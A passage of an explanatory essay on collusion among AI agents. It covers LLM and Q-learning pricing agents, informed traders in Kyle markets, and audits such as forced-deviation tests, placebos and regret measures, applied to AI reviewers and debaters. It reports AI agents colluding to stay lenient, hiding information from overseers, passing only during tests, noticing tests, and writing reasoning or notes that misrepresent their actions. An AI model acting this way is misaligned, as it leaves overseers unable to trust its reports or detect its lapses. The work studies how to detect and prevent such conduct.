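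The low prices in the pairing with a Q-learner also have more than one possible explanation. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. The low prices could just as well come from the Q-learner's change of partner. It had trained against another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues found that even two Q-learners lose most of their coordination when they switch partners. A thousand rounds may have been too few to rebuild it.

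#### Why model size barely matters

Replacing one of the two agents with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered the average price by less than three cents, but the agents took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195.

A smaller model can still see its rival's prices and is still instructed to value the future, so the conditions for collusion are unchanged, and it only has to follow its rival's pricing. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady, changing it 48 times, while the smaller one experimented and changed its price 83 times. Eventually the smaller model kept its price between $1.80 and $1.85, and the larger one priced just below it at $1.75.

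Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in ability can help agents coordinate by giving them the roles of leader and follower. The slower convergence is evidence against the difference having helped here, but the difference clearly did not prevent high prices. Pairing a strong AI with a weaker one from the same family may therefore be a poor safeguard against collusion for an overseer.

#### A newer model follows the prompt too far

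The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, running each five times. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, 57% above the Nash price. Differences between agents again lowered prices, but left them well above the competitive level. The markup was 36% when the agents had unequal patience and 42% when they had unequal data, both higher than any the DeepSeek pairs had reached.

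A price of $2.31 is also too high to maximize the sellers' profit. Under the demand formula, it earns each of them only about 7% more than the Nash price would. The myopic pairs charged too little, about $1.05, which was barely above cost and earned them roughly a tenth of the Nash profit. GPT-5-mini seems to have turned "patient" into very high prices and "myopic" into very low ones, without finding the most profitable price in either case.

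An instruction to avoid collusion brought the patient pairs down to $1.04. But Riemer and colleagues found that with DeepSeek-R1, such instructions either made little difference or pushed prices up towards the monopoly level. Instructions about time were also unreliable. When Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Their wording was milder than a discount factor of zero, so the results do not contradict each other, but an overseer would have to test an instruction on the specific model before relying on it.

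### When both sides take advice from one model

None of these experiments retrained the language models on the results. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) considers in theory what could happen if two sellers relied on the same model and its developer kept retraining it.

The model's propensity, which changes with retraining, is how strongly it leans towards recommending high prices. Its output fidelity is how closely individual recommendations follow that leaning. If fidelity is below a critical value, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above that value, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the model's initial propensity determines which one emerges.

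A simplified version of the reviewer game shows why sharing a model could matter. Two copies of one model review each other, and they make the same choice with probability m. A lenient copy earns 3 points if the other is lenient too and nothing otherwise, so its average is

3m

A copy that reports earns 1 point if the other also reports and 5 if the other is lenient, so its average is

m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

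Leniency earns more on average than reporting once m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. If the developer pools the copies' results and trains the model towards whichever choice earned more, the model becomes more lenient. Yet in any given round, a copy would have earned more by reporting. The pooled results are misleading because when one copy is lenient, the other usually is too. The model can become more lenient in this way without threats, memory of past rounds or concern for the future.

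Cao and Hu add that retraining less often, on larger batches of results, can make collusion more likely. With small batches, a run of chance results may shift a model that tends to set high prices back towards competitive ones, whereas large batches average these results out. Settings that make a model's output more reproducible, which developers often want for other reasons, can also raise fidelity above the critical value.

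This possibility is still theoretical. Fish and colleagues kept their agents' queries out of the training data, so the agents' high prices cannot have come from such a loop. The loop could arise in an oversight market if its AIs were copies of one model that the developer updated on their combined results.

### What messages add

If agents needed messages to collude, blocking messages would be an easy precaution. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a message channel matters. Over 30 rounds, five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. In each round, buyers submitted bids, sellers submitted asking prices, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In half of the sessions, each seller could send the other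 sellers one message per round.

With GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, the average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. There were only 10 sessions of each kind, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped ($88.06 to $92.87 and $86.18 to $89.69). The paper treats $90 as the competitive price because it splits the gains evenly, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. An average of $90.52 is therefore not much evidence of a cartel.

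The sellers did try to coordinate by urging one another to hold firm and not to undercut, and their asking prices became higher and more alike. But total profit was lower with messages ($451) than without ($613), though the intervals again overlapped. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers sold only about half as many lots. They had learned to refuse low offers together, but the buyers did not give in often enough to make it worthwhile.

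The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when all used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from early 2025. It was $89.37 when the two kinds of seller were mixed. The intervals around these averages overlap too.

Agrawal and colleagues then added a supervisor, another language model that read the sellers' messages. If it judged them highly collusive, it limited all later messages to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, and this time the interval was entirely below the one for unsupervised sellers. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate, with messages such as "wait" or a single arrow. Others planned messages that would share information without looking like price fixing.

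The supervisor made almost no difference once the sellers had a strong enough reason to keep prices high. In another set of sessions, each seller's chief executive sent it a message warning that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if margins were poor. Prices rose to $96.26 without the supervisor and $96.16 with it, since policing the sellers' messages did not remove the incentive to keep prices high. A seller threatened with decommissioning has reason to refuse low-priced trades whatever the others do, so these prices may not reflect collusion.

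## AI traders who hold back what they know

Traders that collude make too little use of what they know, so the market price contains less information. For an overseer who runs a prediction market, this would be worse than the high prices that colluding sellers charge, since the overseer runs the market only to get that information.

Economists often study the problem with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Its central idea, as Aldridge (2026) describes it in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, is that an informed trader hides its orders among those of people who trade for unrelated reasons.

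### Kyle's market

In each round, traders buy and sell an asset whose value, v, becomes known at the end. Both v and the price are measured relative to the asset's average value, so either can be negative. Informed traders know v in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random, perhaps because they need cash. A market maker (a dealer, unrelated to Hubinger's market-making scheme) takes the other side of the trades. It sees only the total of all orders, y, and sets the price at p = λy, choosing λ so that the price is its best estimate of v.

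An informed trader that orders x units earns (v − p)x. A larger order earns a profit on more units but moves the price towards v, which shrinks the profit on each unit. Every informed trader therefore holds back somewhat, even without collusion. A trader's order also worsens the price its rivals get. A trader that cares only about its own profit ignores this effect, but a cartel takes it into account and so trades less. The informed traders' knowledge reaches the price only through their orders, so smaller orders leave more of that knowledge hidden among the noise.

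With two informed traders, trader 1 expects to earn (v − λ(x₁ + x₂))x₁, which is highest when x₁ = (v − λx₂)/(2λ). If both traders follow this rule, each orders v/(3λ), the Nash benchmark. A cartel would choose its combined order X to maximise (v − λX)X, which gives v/(2λ) in total, or v/(4λ) each. When the value and the noise both have a variance of 1, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give each trader's order as 0.71v at the Nash benchmark and 0.53v in a cartel.

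These orders determine how much an overseer can learn about the value v. If B is the traders' combined order per unit of v, total orders are Bv plus noise. The value contributes B² to the variance of total orders and the noise contributes 1, so an overseer who sees total orders can recover a share B²/(B² + 1) of the value's variance.

| | Order per trader | B | Share recoverable | Joint profit (Nash = 1) |
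|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 0.71 | 1.41 | 67% | 1 |
| Cartel, λ unchanged | 0.53 | 1.06 | 53% | 1.125 |
| Cartel, market maker re-estimates λ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.06 |

*The recoverable shares and the last row are the author's calculation from the model's equations, not experimental results.*

With λ unchanged, the traders' profit rises by an eighth, while the uncertainty left to the overseer rises by about two-fifths, from 33% to 47% of the original variance. With more traders, collusion would deprive the overseer of more information. By the same calculation, four competing traders remove 80% of the original variance, but a cartel of any size removes only 50% once the market maker has adjusted λ.

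A cartel member has an incentive to cheat, just as a lenient reviewer has an incentive to report. If one trader raises its order from 0.53 to 0.80 per unit of v, it earns 12.5% more that round and the other earns 25% less. If traders could see each other's orders, the threat of permanent competition would deter this in a typical round once δ reached about 0.53. But in Kyle's market, a trader sees only the price, which noise also affects.

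### Learning to trade cautiously

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learners into a market based on Kyle's model. In the main experiments, two algorithms traded a new asset every round, with δ = 0.95. Each received the current asset's value and stored the previous asset's value and price. It chose among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. The market maker re-estimated its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds.

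The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. Each session continued until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds, depending on the settings.

They also added investors who ignore news about the asset, buying when its price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. The market maker now takes its own inventory into account as well as the accuracy of its prices. It sets prices mainly to balance buyers and sellers if there are many of these investors, while the market stays close to the one in Kyle's original model if there are few.

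Dou and colleagues measured profits with the index Δ. They measured how informative prices were by dividing the variance of the informed traders' combined orders by the variance of the noise orders. In the example above, this ratio is B², which falls from 2 at the Nash benchmark to 1.125 in a cartel with λ unchanged.

The algorithms earned supracompetitive profits at every noise level the researchers tried, but for different reasons:

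| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Many investors who ignore news** | Threats of punishment | Learning bias |
| **Few such investors** | Learning bias | Learning bias |

Threats fail in the bottom row even with little noise because informed traders in Kyle's market scale their orders to the noise. If the noise is halved, they halve their orders too, so the price reveals no more about what a rival did.

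### Punishing a price that moves too far

With little noise and many investors who ignored news, Δ averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the Nash level. The percentage is small because even two traders who colluded fully would earn only about an eighth more than if they competed.

The algorithms could not see each other's orders, but they could compare the last price with the last asset's value. They traded cautiously after a moderate price move, but after a large one both traded aggressively in the next round, which reduced both their profits.

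Dou and colleagues explain how such a strategy could emerge. During early random exploration, large orders look best, so the algorithms begin by trading aggressively. Once both do so, their profits fall, and so do their estimates of what large orders will earn. Eventually, cautious orders look better after a moderate price movement. Cautious trading then produces another moderate movement, which keeps the pair in this profitable pattern. After a large movement, aggressive trading still looks best, so the algorithms return to it, and that return acts as the punishment.

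To test this, the researchers added bursts of noise orders. The algorithms did not respond to a burst about 0.25% the size of one algorithm's usual order. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% triggered similarly aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker response in the round after. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, Δ fell to zero. This is good evidence that the profits depended on being able to react to the price.

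The overseer's loss here differs from the one calculated for Kyle's market. With these settings, the informed traders' combined orders are typically more than 2,000 times as large as the noise, so an observer who saw total orders and knew the traders' strategy could work out the value almost exactly, with or without a cartel. But anyone who took the price as the true value would be misled. By calculation, the price moves about two-thirds of the way from the average to the true value under competition, and only halfway under a full cartel.

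### Caution learned from bad luck

When noise was high, the algorithms did not react to price movements, yet Δ was again well above zero. Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning, in which the algorithms abandon aggressive orders too soon.

Suppose v is 1 in the two-trader example and the rival orders 0.53. An order of 0.80 earns more on average than an order of 0.53 (0.30 compared with 0.27), but it is riskier. If noise traders buy 2 units, they push the price above the asset's value, and the larger order loses 0.45 while the smaller one loses 0.23. If they sell 2 units, the larger order earns 1.05 and the smaller one earns 0.77.

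1. An algorithm places the large order a few times when noise traders are buying too. It loses money, and its estimate for the large order drops below its estimate for the small one.
2. Because it usually chooses the order with the highest estimate, it mostly stops placing the large one. With few new results, the estimate stays too low.
3. Good luck has no such lasting effect. If noise traders sell and the large order earns an unusually high profit, its estimate becomes too high. But the algorithm then keeps placing the order, and average results bring the estimate back down.
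4. Mistakes that favour caution therefore last longer than mistakes that favour aggression. Large orders suffer most because noise affects their profits more.
5. Both algorithms end up placing small orders. Each benefits from the other's caution, so both earn more than at the Nash benchmark.

More training does not necessarily fix this. The algorithms used a constant learning rate of 0.01, so however long they train, each estimate stays about as noisy as an average of 200 results. In the example, the typical error in the large order's estimate would be about 0.027, nearly as large as the order's true advantage of 0.033.

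This bias could make each algorithm too cautious independently, because none of the first four steps depends on what the rival does. The spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described, by contrast, needs two learners reacting to each other.

The two routes respond differently to changes in the market. More noise weakens the threats but strengthens the learning bias, so profits are lowest at intermediate noise levels. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.95 increased Δ when noise was low and barely changed it when noise was high. Adding traders lowered Δ at both noise levels, but when noise was low the decline began only at around four traders.

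Making AIs short-sighted or erasing their memory would therefore do little to reduce the learning bias. Dou and colleagues warn that restricting the algorithms' memory or complexity could even make it worse. According to Tran and Yu, the bias disappears when the algorithm updates its estimates for the orders it did not place as well as the one it did.

Whether all this is collusion depends on the definition. Dou and colleagues count any outcome in which traders earn more than they would under competition and could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not qualify under the stricter definition of Calvano and colleagues. The bias produces a cartel-like outcome that nobody enforces. Tran and Yu confirmed this in a Kyle market, where they made one trader trade more and its rival did not react.

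Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. This objection is weak against the punishment route, which is ordinary tacit collusion, but stronger against the learning bias, where the traders are only being too careful.

### When everyone gains from a wrong price

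Prices can also end up wrong because all the traders already own the asset. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker and a market taker who each hold cash and some of the asset. The taker decides how much to buy or sell, and the maker decides how far each purchase or sale moves the price. Both want to increase their wealth, defined as their cash plus the value of their holdings at the current market price.

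Trading only moves cash and assets between the maker and the taker, so their combined wealth changes only when the price of those assets changes. If the maker holds 40 units and the taker 60, a $1 rise in the price earns the maker $40 and the taker $60. Each therefore has a reason to help raise the price.

Foscari and colleagues prove that the maker and taker reach persistent overpricing in finite time under a broad class of simple learning rules, which repeatedly adjust a strategy in the direction that increases wealth. In their simulations, the two learn strategies under which purchases raise the price but sales no longer lower it. This can happen without either one threatening the other or considering the future.

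The model leaves out outside traders and regulators who might stop the drift, and the researchers do not present it as a forecast. Under the model, the drift should not happen in futures and options markets, where every contract one party holds is matched by another party's obligation, so total holdings are zero. A price rise then only moves wealth from one party to the other, so traders have no shared reason to inflate the price.

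A prediction market normally has this property too, since one trader's gain is another's loss. The market would lose it if the overseer gave every AI a starting stock of "yes" contracts and scored the AIs on the current price, because they could then all gain by pushing the price up. Scoring them on the eventual answer would be safer because an inflated price does not change what a contract pays.

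### What changes in an oversight market

An oversight market needs assets whose values become known, as Kyle's do. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) start with prediction markets when designing markets for AI traders, partly because the questions in them resolve. But they note that people still decide the outcomes and that automating this remains an open problem. If a question resolves to the overseer's own later belief, traders might also profit by influencing that belief.

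In Kyle's market, informed traders profit from noise traders' losses. The AI traders' profits would probably have to come from somewhere else, because few people would trade at random on whether a piece of AI-written code contains a flaw, and Chen and colleagues observe that most prediction markets attract little trading. An overseer can instead subsidise trading with a logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker devised by the economist Robin Hanson that limits how much the overseer can lose.

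Under this rule, a trader that moves the price from p to q receives

b ln(q/p) if the answer is yes, and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is no,

where b sets the size of the subsidy. Suppose b is 100 points and the price starts at 50%. One AI raises it to 70% and another to 90%. If the answer is yes, they earn 34 and 25 points, 59 in total, exactly what a single move from 50% to 90% would have earned. Their joint pay depends only on where the price started and where it ended.

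This removes the cartel's reason to hold back. If the two AIs together have good reason to believe there is a 90% chance the answer is yes, leaving the price at 70% earns them 25 points on average, and moving it to 90% earns them 37. They gain jointly by revealing what they know, unlike the traders in Kyle's market, who gain jointly by hiding it. This holds only for the final price of one question. An AI may still withhold information for a while to profit from it later, and Chen and colleagues list strategic withholding among the problems a payment rule must deal with.

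The learning bias could persist under a scoring rule. An AI that moves the price from 70% to 90% earns 25 points if the answer is yes and loses 110 if it is no. If it is 90% confident in yes, it gains on average by making the move. But a learning algorithm that has a few such losses early might stop making large moves, much as the traders stopped placing large orders. This is an inference from how the bias works, since Dou and colleagues did not test scoring rules.

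An overseer would also ask many different questions, each only once. That alone would not stop the AIs from punishing deviations, because Dou and colleagues' algorithms traded a new asset every round and still learned to punish. They could do this because the same traders met again and soon learned the previous asset's value. Deviations would take longer to detect if the questions took months to resolve, and they would be harder to punish if the participants changed. Neither precaution would help if the AIs had become too cautious during training.

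Adding traders helps only if they know different things. Chen and colleagues argue that agreement among copies of one agent should count as one source. Otherwise, an overseer who sees ten copies settle on an estimate of 70% might mistake their shared caution for independent confirmation.

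## Testing whether anyone enforces the cartel: a 2026 audit of learning agents

Some of the algorithms described so far kept their profits high by punishing rivals, and others did so because they had learned badly. In October 2026, Tran and Yu published an audit designed to tell the two apart. They applied it to Q-learners, small language models they trained themselves, and thirteen language models they only prompted. The agents played Calvano and colleagues' pricing game or traded in Kyle's market.

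### A price cut in a copied market

The main test is a forced deviation (a price cut), which Calvano and colleagues had already used on Q-learners. It is harder to run on language models because they choose their words partly at random, so two copies of a market would diverge even without a price cut. Tran and Yu copy the whole market, including every agent's history and notes, and give both copies the same random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random choices). The copies should then behave identically until the price cut in one copy changes what its agents see.

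The researchers checked this by running pairs of copies without a price cut. The answers matched in 94–98% of calls to models they ran on their own machines, but in 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's service does not follow seeds reliably. The mismatches add noise to the results but do not bias them.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81. In one copy, the researchers replace one firm's price with 1.63, a 10% cut, for a single round. If the rival then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1 per unit. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

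Values in between are harder to interpret, because even a firm that only maximises its current profit lowers its price somewhat when its rival is cheaper. At these prices, it would follow about 0.43 of the cut. Tran and Yu work out what each response would mean for the firm that made the cut:

| Rival's next price | Response per unit | Cutter's overall gain, relative to one round's Nash profit |
|---|---|---|
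| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | +18% |
| 1.73 (ordinary competitor) | 0.43 | about 0 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 1 | −24% |

*The rival reacts for one round, the cutter goes straight back to 1.81, and δ is 0.95.*

Even an ordinary competitor's response wipes out the gain from this price cut, so the fact that the cut is unprofitable is weak evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu therefore also require the response to be clearly larger than an ordinary competitor's, which is close to the stricter standard Dorner proposed. They do not ask why the rival responds. A rival that simply copies the other agent's last price can enforce a cartel as well as one that makes a deliberate threat.

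### Checking the test itself

The second test uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude because they are myopic or trade alone. If a placebo's behaviour looks just as collusive as the studied agent's, strategy probably doesn't explain the studied agent's behaviour.

The third test changes the units. If every price and cost is ten times as high, an agent that has learned how the market works charges ten times as much, and its position between the Nash and monopoly prices stays the same. One trained model had instead learned to always add 0.50 to its cost. With a cost of 1, this put it almost exactly at the Nash price of 1.47, but with a cost of 10 it charged 10.50, well below the Nash price of 14.73.

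In Kyle's market, the researchers changed the amount of noise trading instead. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, barely adjusted their orders when the noise changed. The pair scored −5.10 with little noise and 1.37 with more on an index like Δ but based on order sizes, so someone who tested only the noisier market might have reported a cartel.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the audit detects agents known to punish. In the pricing game, Q-learners lowered their prices by 1.3 times the size of a rival's cut, and Qwen3-8B agents instructed to retaliate lowered theirs by 1.72 times. The rival's cut lost money in both cases. In Kyle's market, the audit could not detect instructed punishers when those agents saw only the total of all orders, because noise triggered their punishments so often that a real deviation made no measurable difference.

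The Q-learners cut their prices about as much after a rival *raised* its price as after a rival lowered it. They seem to react to any departure from the usual prices, which fits less well with the idea that the cuts are a threat to deter undercutting.

### Training against three kinds of rival

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. It runs several versions of the same session, compares the profit that followed each choice with the group's average, and makes the better choices more likely. Before training, the model typically charged 8.60, more than four times the monopoly price, and ignored its rival.

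In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost, and its price still did not respond to its rival's. Tran and Yu explain that a copy never cheats systematically, so nothing in the training makes one firm's price depend on the other's. The same thing happened in Kyle's market, where the model learned in self-play to order exactly the asset's value. At one noise level, this rule earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, as much as a cartel would. But the model traded the same way when it was alone, and it learned the same rule when it was myopic.

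The second training rival played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged in the previous round. A price cut against this rival wins customers for one round, but the rival matches it in the next. The model learned to keep its price high.

The third rival, a cheater, normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third round on it cut its price by 10–25% in about half the rounds. The model learned to copy each cut, which was immediately profitable because the cheater usually went back to the monopoly price.

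The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself:

| Trained against | Price | Profit (Nash = 1) | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | None | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No |

*The last row describes the first of nine training runs.*

The last two pairs both charge twice their cost and earn nearly the same profit, but only the pair trained against the cheater enforces that price. The models trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish price cuts themselves. Either of them could have gained about 39% of a round's Nash profit by cutting its price once. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly identified the one that punished.

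However, the enforcement was weak. Only four of the nine models trained against the cheater enforced high prices when paired with themselves, two of them narrowly. In three other pairs, prices were just as high, but a model could profit by cutting its price 10%. In the last two pairs, the models drove prices down to cost or below.

Matching a price cut punishes the cutter only mildly. A 10% cut from 2.00 gains the cutter 0.395 of a round's Nash profit, and a matching cut in the next round costs it 0.434. If the two copies keep taking turns at the lower price, cutting is unprofitable only when the discount factor δ is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, while a 20% cut lost heavily.

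#### A punishment the models almost never tried

The model could stop the cheater from undercutting for ten rounds by answering a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the cut and the Nash price. Such a price war cost 27% of one round's Nash profit. Over a 16-round session, answering every cut this way would have earned 5% more than the best alternative.

None of the nine models learned to respond to a price cut with a price war. Each tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about thirty times as much experience.

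When the researchers replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and trained it on the results, the model learned to wage price wars in all four runs. But in three of them, its copies did so only in situations like those in training, either after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. At the price where they normally settled, they only matched a 10% cut. An auditor who tested only that price would have missed the harsher punishment.

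This dependence on what a model happens to try also means that high prices can last without enforcement. Tran and Yu gave one of the enforcing models 50 more rounds of training in self-play. By the end, a 10% price cut would have been slightly profitable, but the copies still charged 2.00. Every version of every session was the same, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. An overseer therefore can't assume that further training will break up leniency that nobody enforces, because the AIs may never try anything else.

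### Prompted models, and the one that punished

The language models that Tran and Yu only prompted rarely punished anyone. Across 140 tests of traders with no instruction to punish, only two showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Most of these traders followed crude rules, but GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, traded at the Nash level.

Of nine models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. Under Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, when the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the rival's cut, compared with 0.37 for an ordinary competitor. Its written plans included the rule of matching cuts, for example "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

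GPT-5.2 could punish, but it did not reliably collude successfully. In two of eight sessions, the pair settled at cartel-like prices, including the 1.81 in the example above. Another pair settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, one charged very unequal prices, and two were still lowering their prices after 100 rounds. The average profit was 1.14 times the Nash profit, but with only eight sessions this ratio was not significantly above 1.

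The researchers rebuilt the session that had settled at 1.81 and changed only the stated objective, so that future profits no longer counted. The agents had the same price history and plans, including the rule to match cuts, but they now lowered their prices by only 0.40 for each unit of a cut, no more than an ordinary competitor would. This is promising for preventing collusion with a myopic objective, although the result comes from four price cuts in one session with one model.

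### Price records and written plans as evidence

Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment from ordinary price records, using a regression that estimates how much one firm's price follows the other's previous price. For GPT-4 with the profit prompt, the estimate was about 0.10.

Tran and Yu obtained an estimate of 0.21 from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, after telling it that only the current round's profit mattered. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish a rival's price cut, and in the forced-deviation test these agents lowered their own prices in response by less than an ordinary competitor would. The estimate can still be positive because even ordinary competitors' prices tend to move together.

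The same regression can also miss real enforcement. The pair trained against the cheater charged 2.00 in nearly every round, which leaves no price movements to analyse. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it may have punished, but the price records are not good evidence that it did.

The agents' written responses were not a much better guide to whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but some open models that never retaliated also mentioned them, in up to 16% of theirs.

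Messages between agents were even more misleading as evidence of a cartel. When Tran and Yu let pairs of Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per round, around 80% of the messages proposed acting together.\* A cartel in Kyle's market trades less, but these messages more often proposed trading more. The traders ended up far more aggressive than the Nash benchmark and lost money. None of their messages threatened punishment, and none of the traders responded to a forced deviation.

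*\*This leaves out messages that gave the asset's value as zero, when trading little is the best choice anyway.*

Lee and Park (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Faithful yet Collusive* by studying the written reasoning of nine language models that set prices. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately stated that it meant to cooperate but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning most accurately described how it arrived at its prices still charged more than the Nash price.

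### Auditing the records instead

A regulator usually cannot copy a market and force a company to cut its price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed an audit that uses only data recorded while a pricing algorithm runs. The audit estimates the seller's calibrated regret, which measures, for each price the seller used, how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions, with everyone else behaving as they did. A seller with low regret was already close to its most profitable response, as a competitive seller would be.

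In the reviewer game, a lenient AI with a lenient partner earns 3 points when it could have earned 5 by reporting, so its regret is 2 points per round. When two firms both charge 1.81, each passes up about 12% of its current profit by not cutting its price to around 1.62, according to the demand formula.

This audit would not distinguish between the two trained pairs that charged 2.00. It measures regret with the rival's behaviour held fixed, which leaves out retaliation, and by that measure both pairs pass up the same profit. The audit is therefore suited to catching high prices whatever their cause, but not to finding out whether a threat exists.

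The original audit required the algorithm to charge every possible price with some probability, so that the audit could estimate what other prices would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tried. It also shows that a weaker measure, which compares the seller's earnings only with what the best single fixed price would have earned, is not enough. A rival can manipulate some algorithms that do well on that measure into charging high prices, while both sellers still pass.

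The main weakness of these audits is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. A high price looks competitive if the seller's costs are high. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learners charging supracompetitive prices passed when the auditor allowed for too wide a range of costs. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

An overseer who set the rewards would know them, but would not know what each reviewer had noticed. A reviewer that saw a lapse and kept quiet would look the same as one that missed it. If the auditor assumes the reviewer missed the lapse, it will conclude that the reviewer had nothing to report and calculate its regret as zero. The overseer could plant lapses of known difficulty to test what the reviewer can spot, but a reviewer that kept quiet about those too would seem less able than it is.

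In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study agents that are supposed to cooperate, so they define regret differently, as how far the group falls short of the best result on its shared task. They define collusion as two or more agents coordinating to steer the group away from that task. This regret measures the harm to whoever set the task. Like the seller's regret, it does not show whether anyone would punish an agent that left the coalition.

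Hartline, Long and Zhang also give two reasons to distrust tests run outside normal operation. Simulated inputs may miss the conditions under which an algorithm colludes, and software may behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. Tran and Yu's method is less exposed to the first problem because each copy starts from a market already in progress, but software that behaves well only during tests could still pass.

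### How far the results reach

The audit's logic is stronger than its evidence about AI in general. The trained models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained for at most a few hundred steps. Four of the nine runs enforced high prices, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. Larger models might discover punishments that these models almost never tried, although untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often.

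Both markets are also much simpler than real ones. The forced deviations lasted only one round, so an agent that tolerates one price cut but retaliates against the third would look harmless.

An agent's pricing can also depend on its prompt. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of nineteen trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Twelve of them then abandoned the price they had learned and charged exactly 1.34 in at least 90% of rounds. A finding about an agent under one prompt may therefore not apply under another.

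### The same test on AI reviewers

Tran and Yu did not test reviewers or debaters. An overseer could adapt their method to the reviewer game as follows, but this proposal has no results yet.

1. Plant some known lapses in both AIs' work and let the pair review each other until their behaviour settles. Save everything, including their notes and past scores.
2. Make two copies with the same random seeds and the same upcoming work. In one copy, replace A's lenient review with an accurate report of a planted lapse in B's work.
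3. Over the next several rounds, compare how many of A's planted lapses B reports in each copy.
4. Add up A's discounted points in both copies to see whether reporting paid.

A reviewer that maximizes only its points for the current round reports in both copies, so the baseline response is zero. If B is lenient in the unaltered copy but starts reporting in the altered one, A's report caused the change. This retaliation enforces leniency only if it lasts long enough to deter A. In this game, one round is too short, but two are enough if A is patient.

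B might also have an innocent reason to become stricter, since A's report could have taught it what counts as a lapse. To separate the two explanations, a third copy could have the overseer report the same lapse in B's work, with the same effect on B's score. If B becomes equally strict towards A, it has probably just raised its standards. If B becomes strict only when the report comes from A, it is retaliating.

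The other checks carry over easily. Reviewers whose partner never reviews their work can serve as placebos, because they have no retaliation to fear. If they are lenient too, threats are not needed to explain the leniency. Multiplying all the points by ten should not change how the reviewers behave. Before trusting a negative result, the overseer should instruct one reviewer to retaliate and confirm that the test detects it. Since the trained models' price wars depended on the situation, the test should also cover early and late rounds, minor and serious lapses, and several reports in a row.

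Debaters would need a different comparison, because attacking each other is their job, so a sharp reply within the same debate is not punishment. The overseer could make one debater expose a flaw that it normally lets pass, then check whether its opponent attacks that debater harder in later debates on other questions. This test only makes sense if the two meet again and can learn what the other did before.

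An overseer is better placed to run such tests than a competition regulator, since a developer can copy its own AIs and their working environment. A capable model might still notice the test. In Tran and Yu's version, the researchers replace the deviating agent's action but let it write its own notes, so A's notes could describe a lenient review when the record shows a report. B would see nothing odd, so its response is the more trustworthy of the two measurements. A might realise it is being tested and change its later behaviour, which could change the points it earns.

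## Debate: what fixed-sum rewards prevent and what they leave open

The two reviewers could collude because leniency raised their combined reward from 2 points to 6. In a debate, the overseer can fix the debaters' combined reward in advance, so nothing they do changes it.

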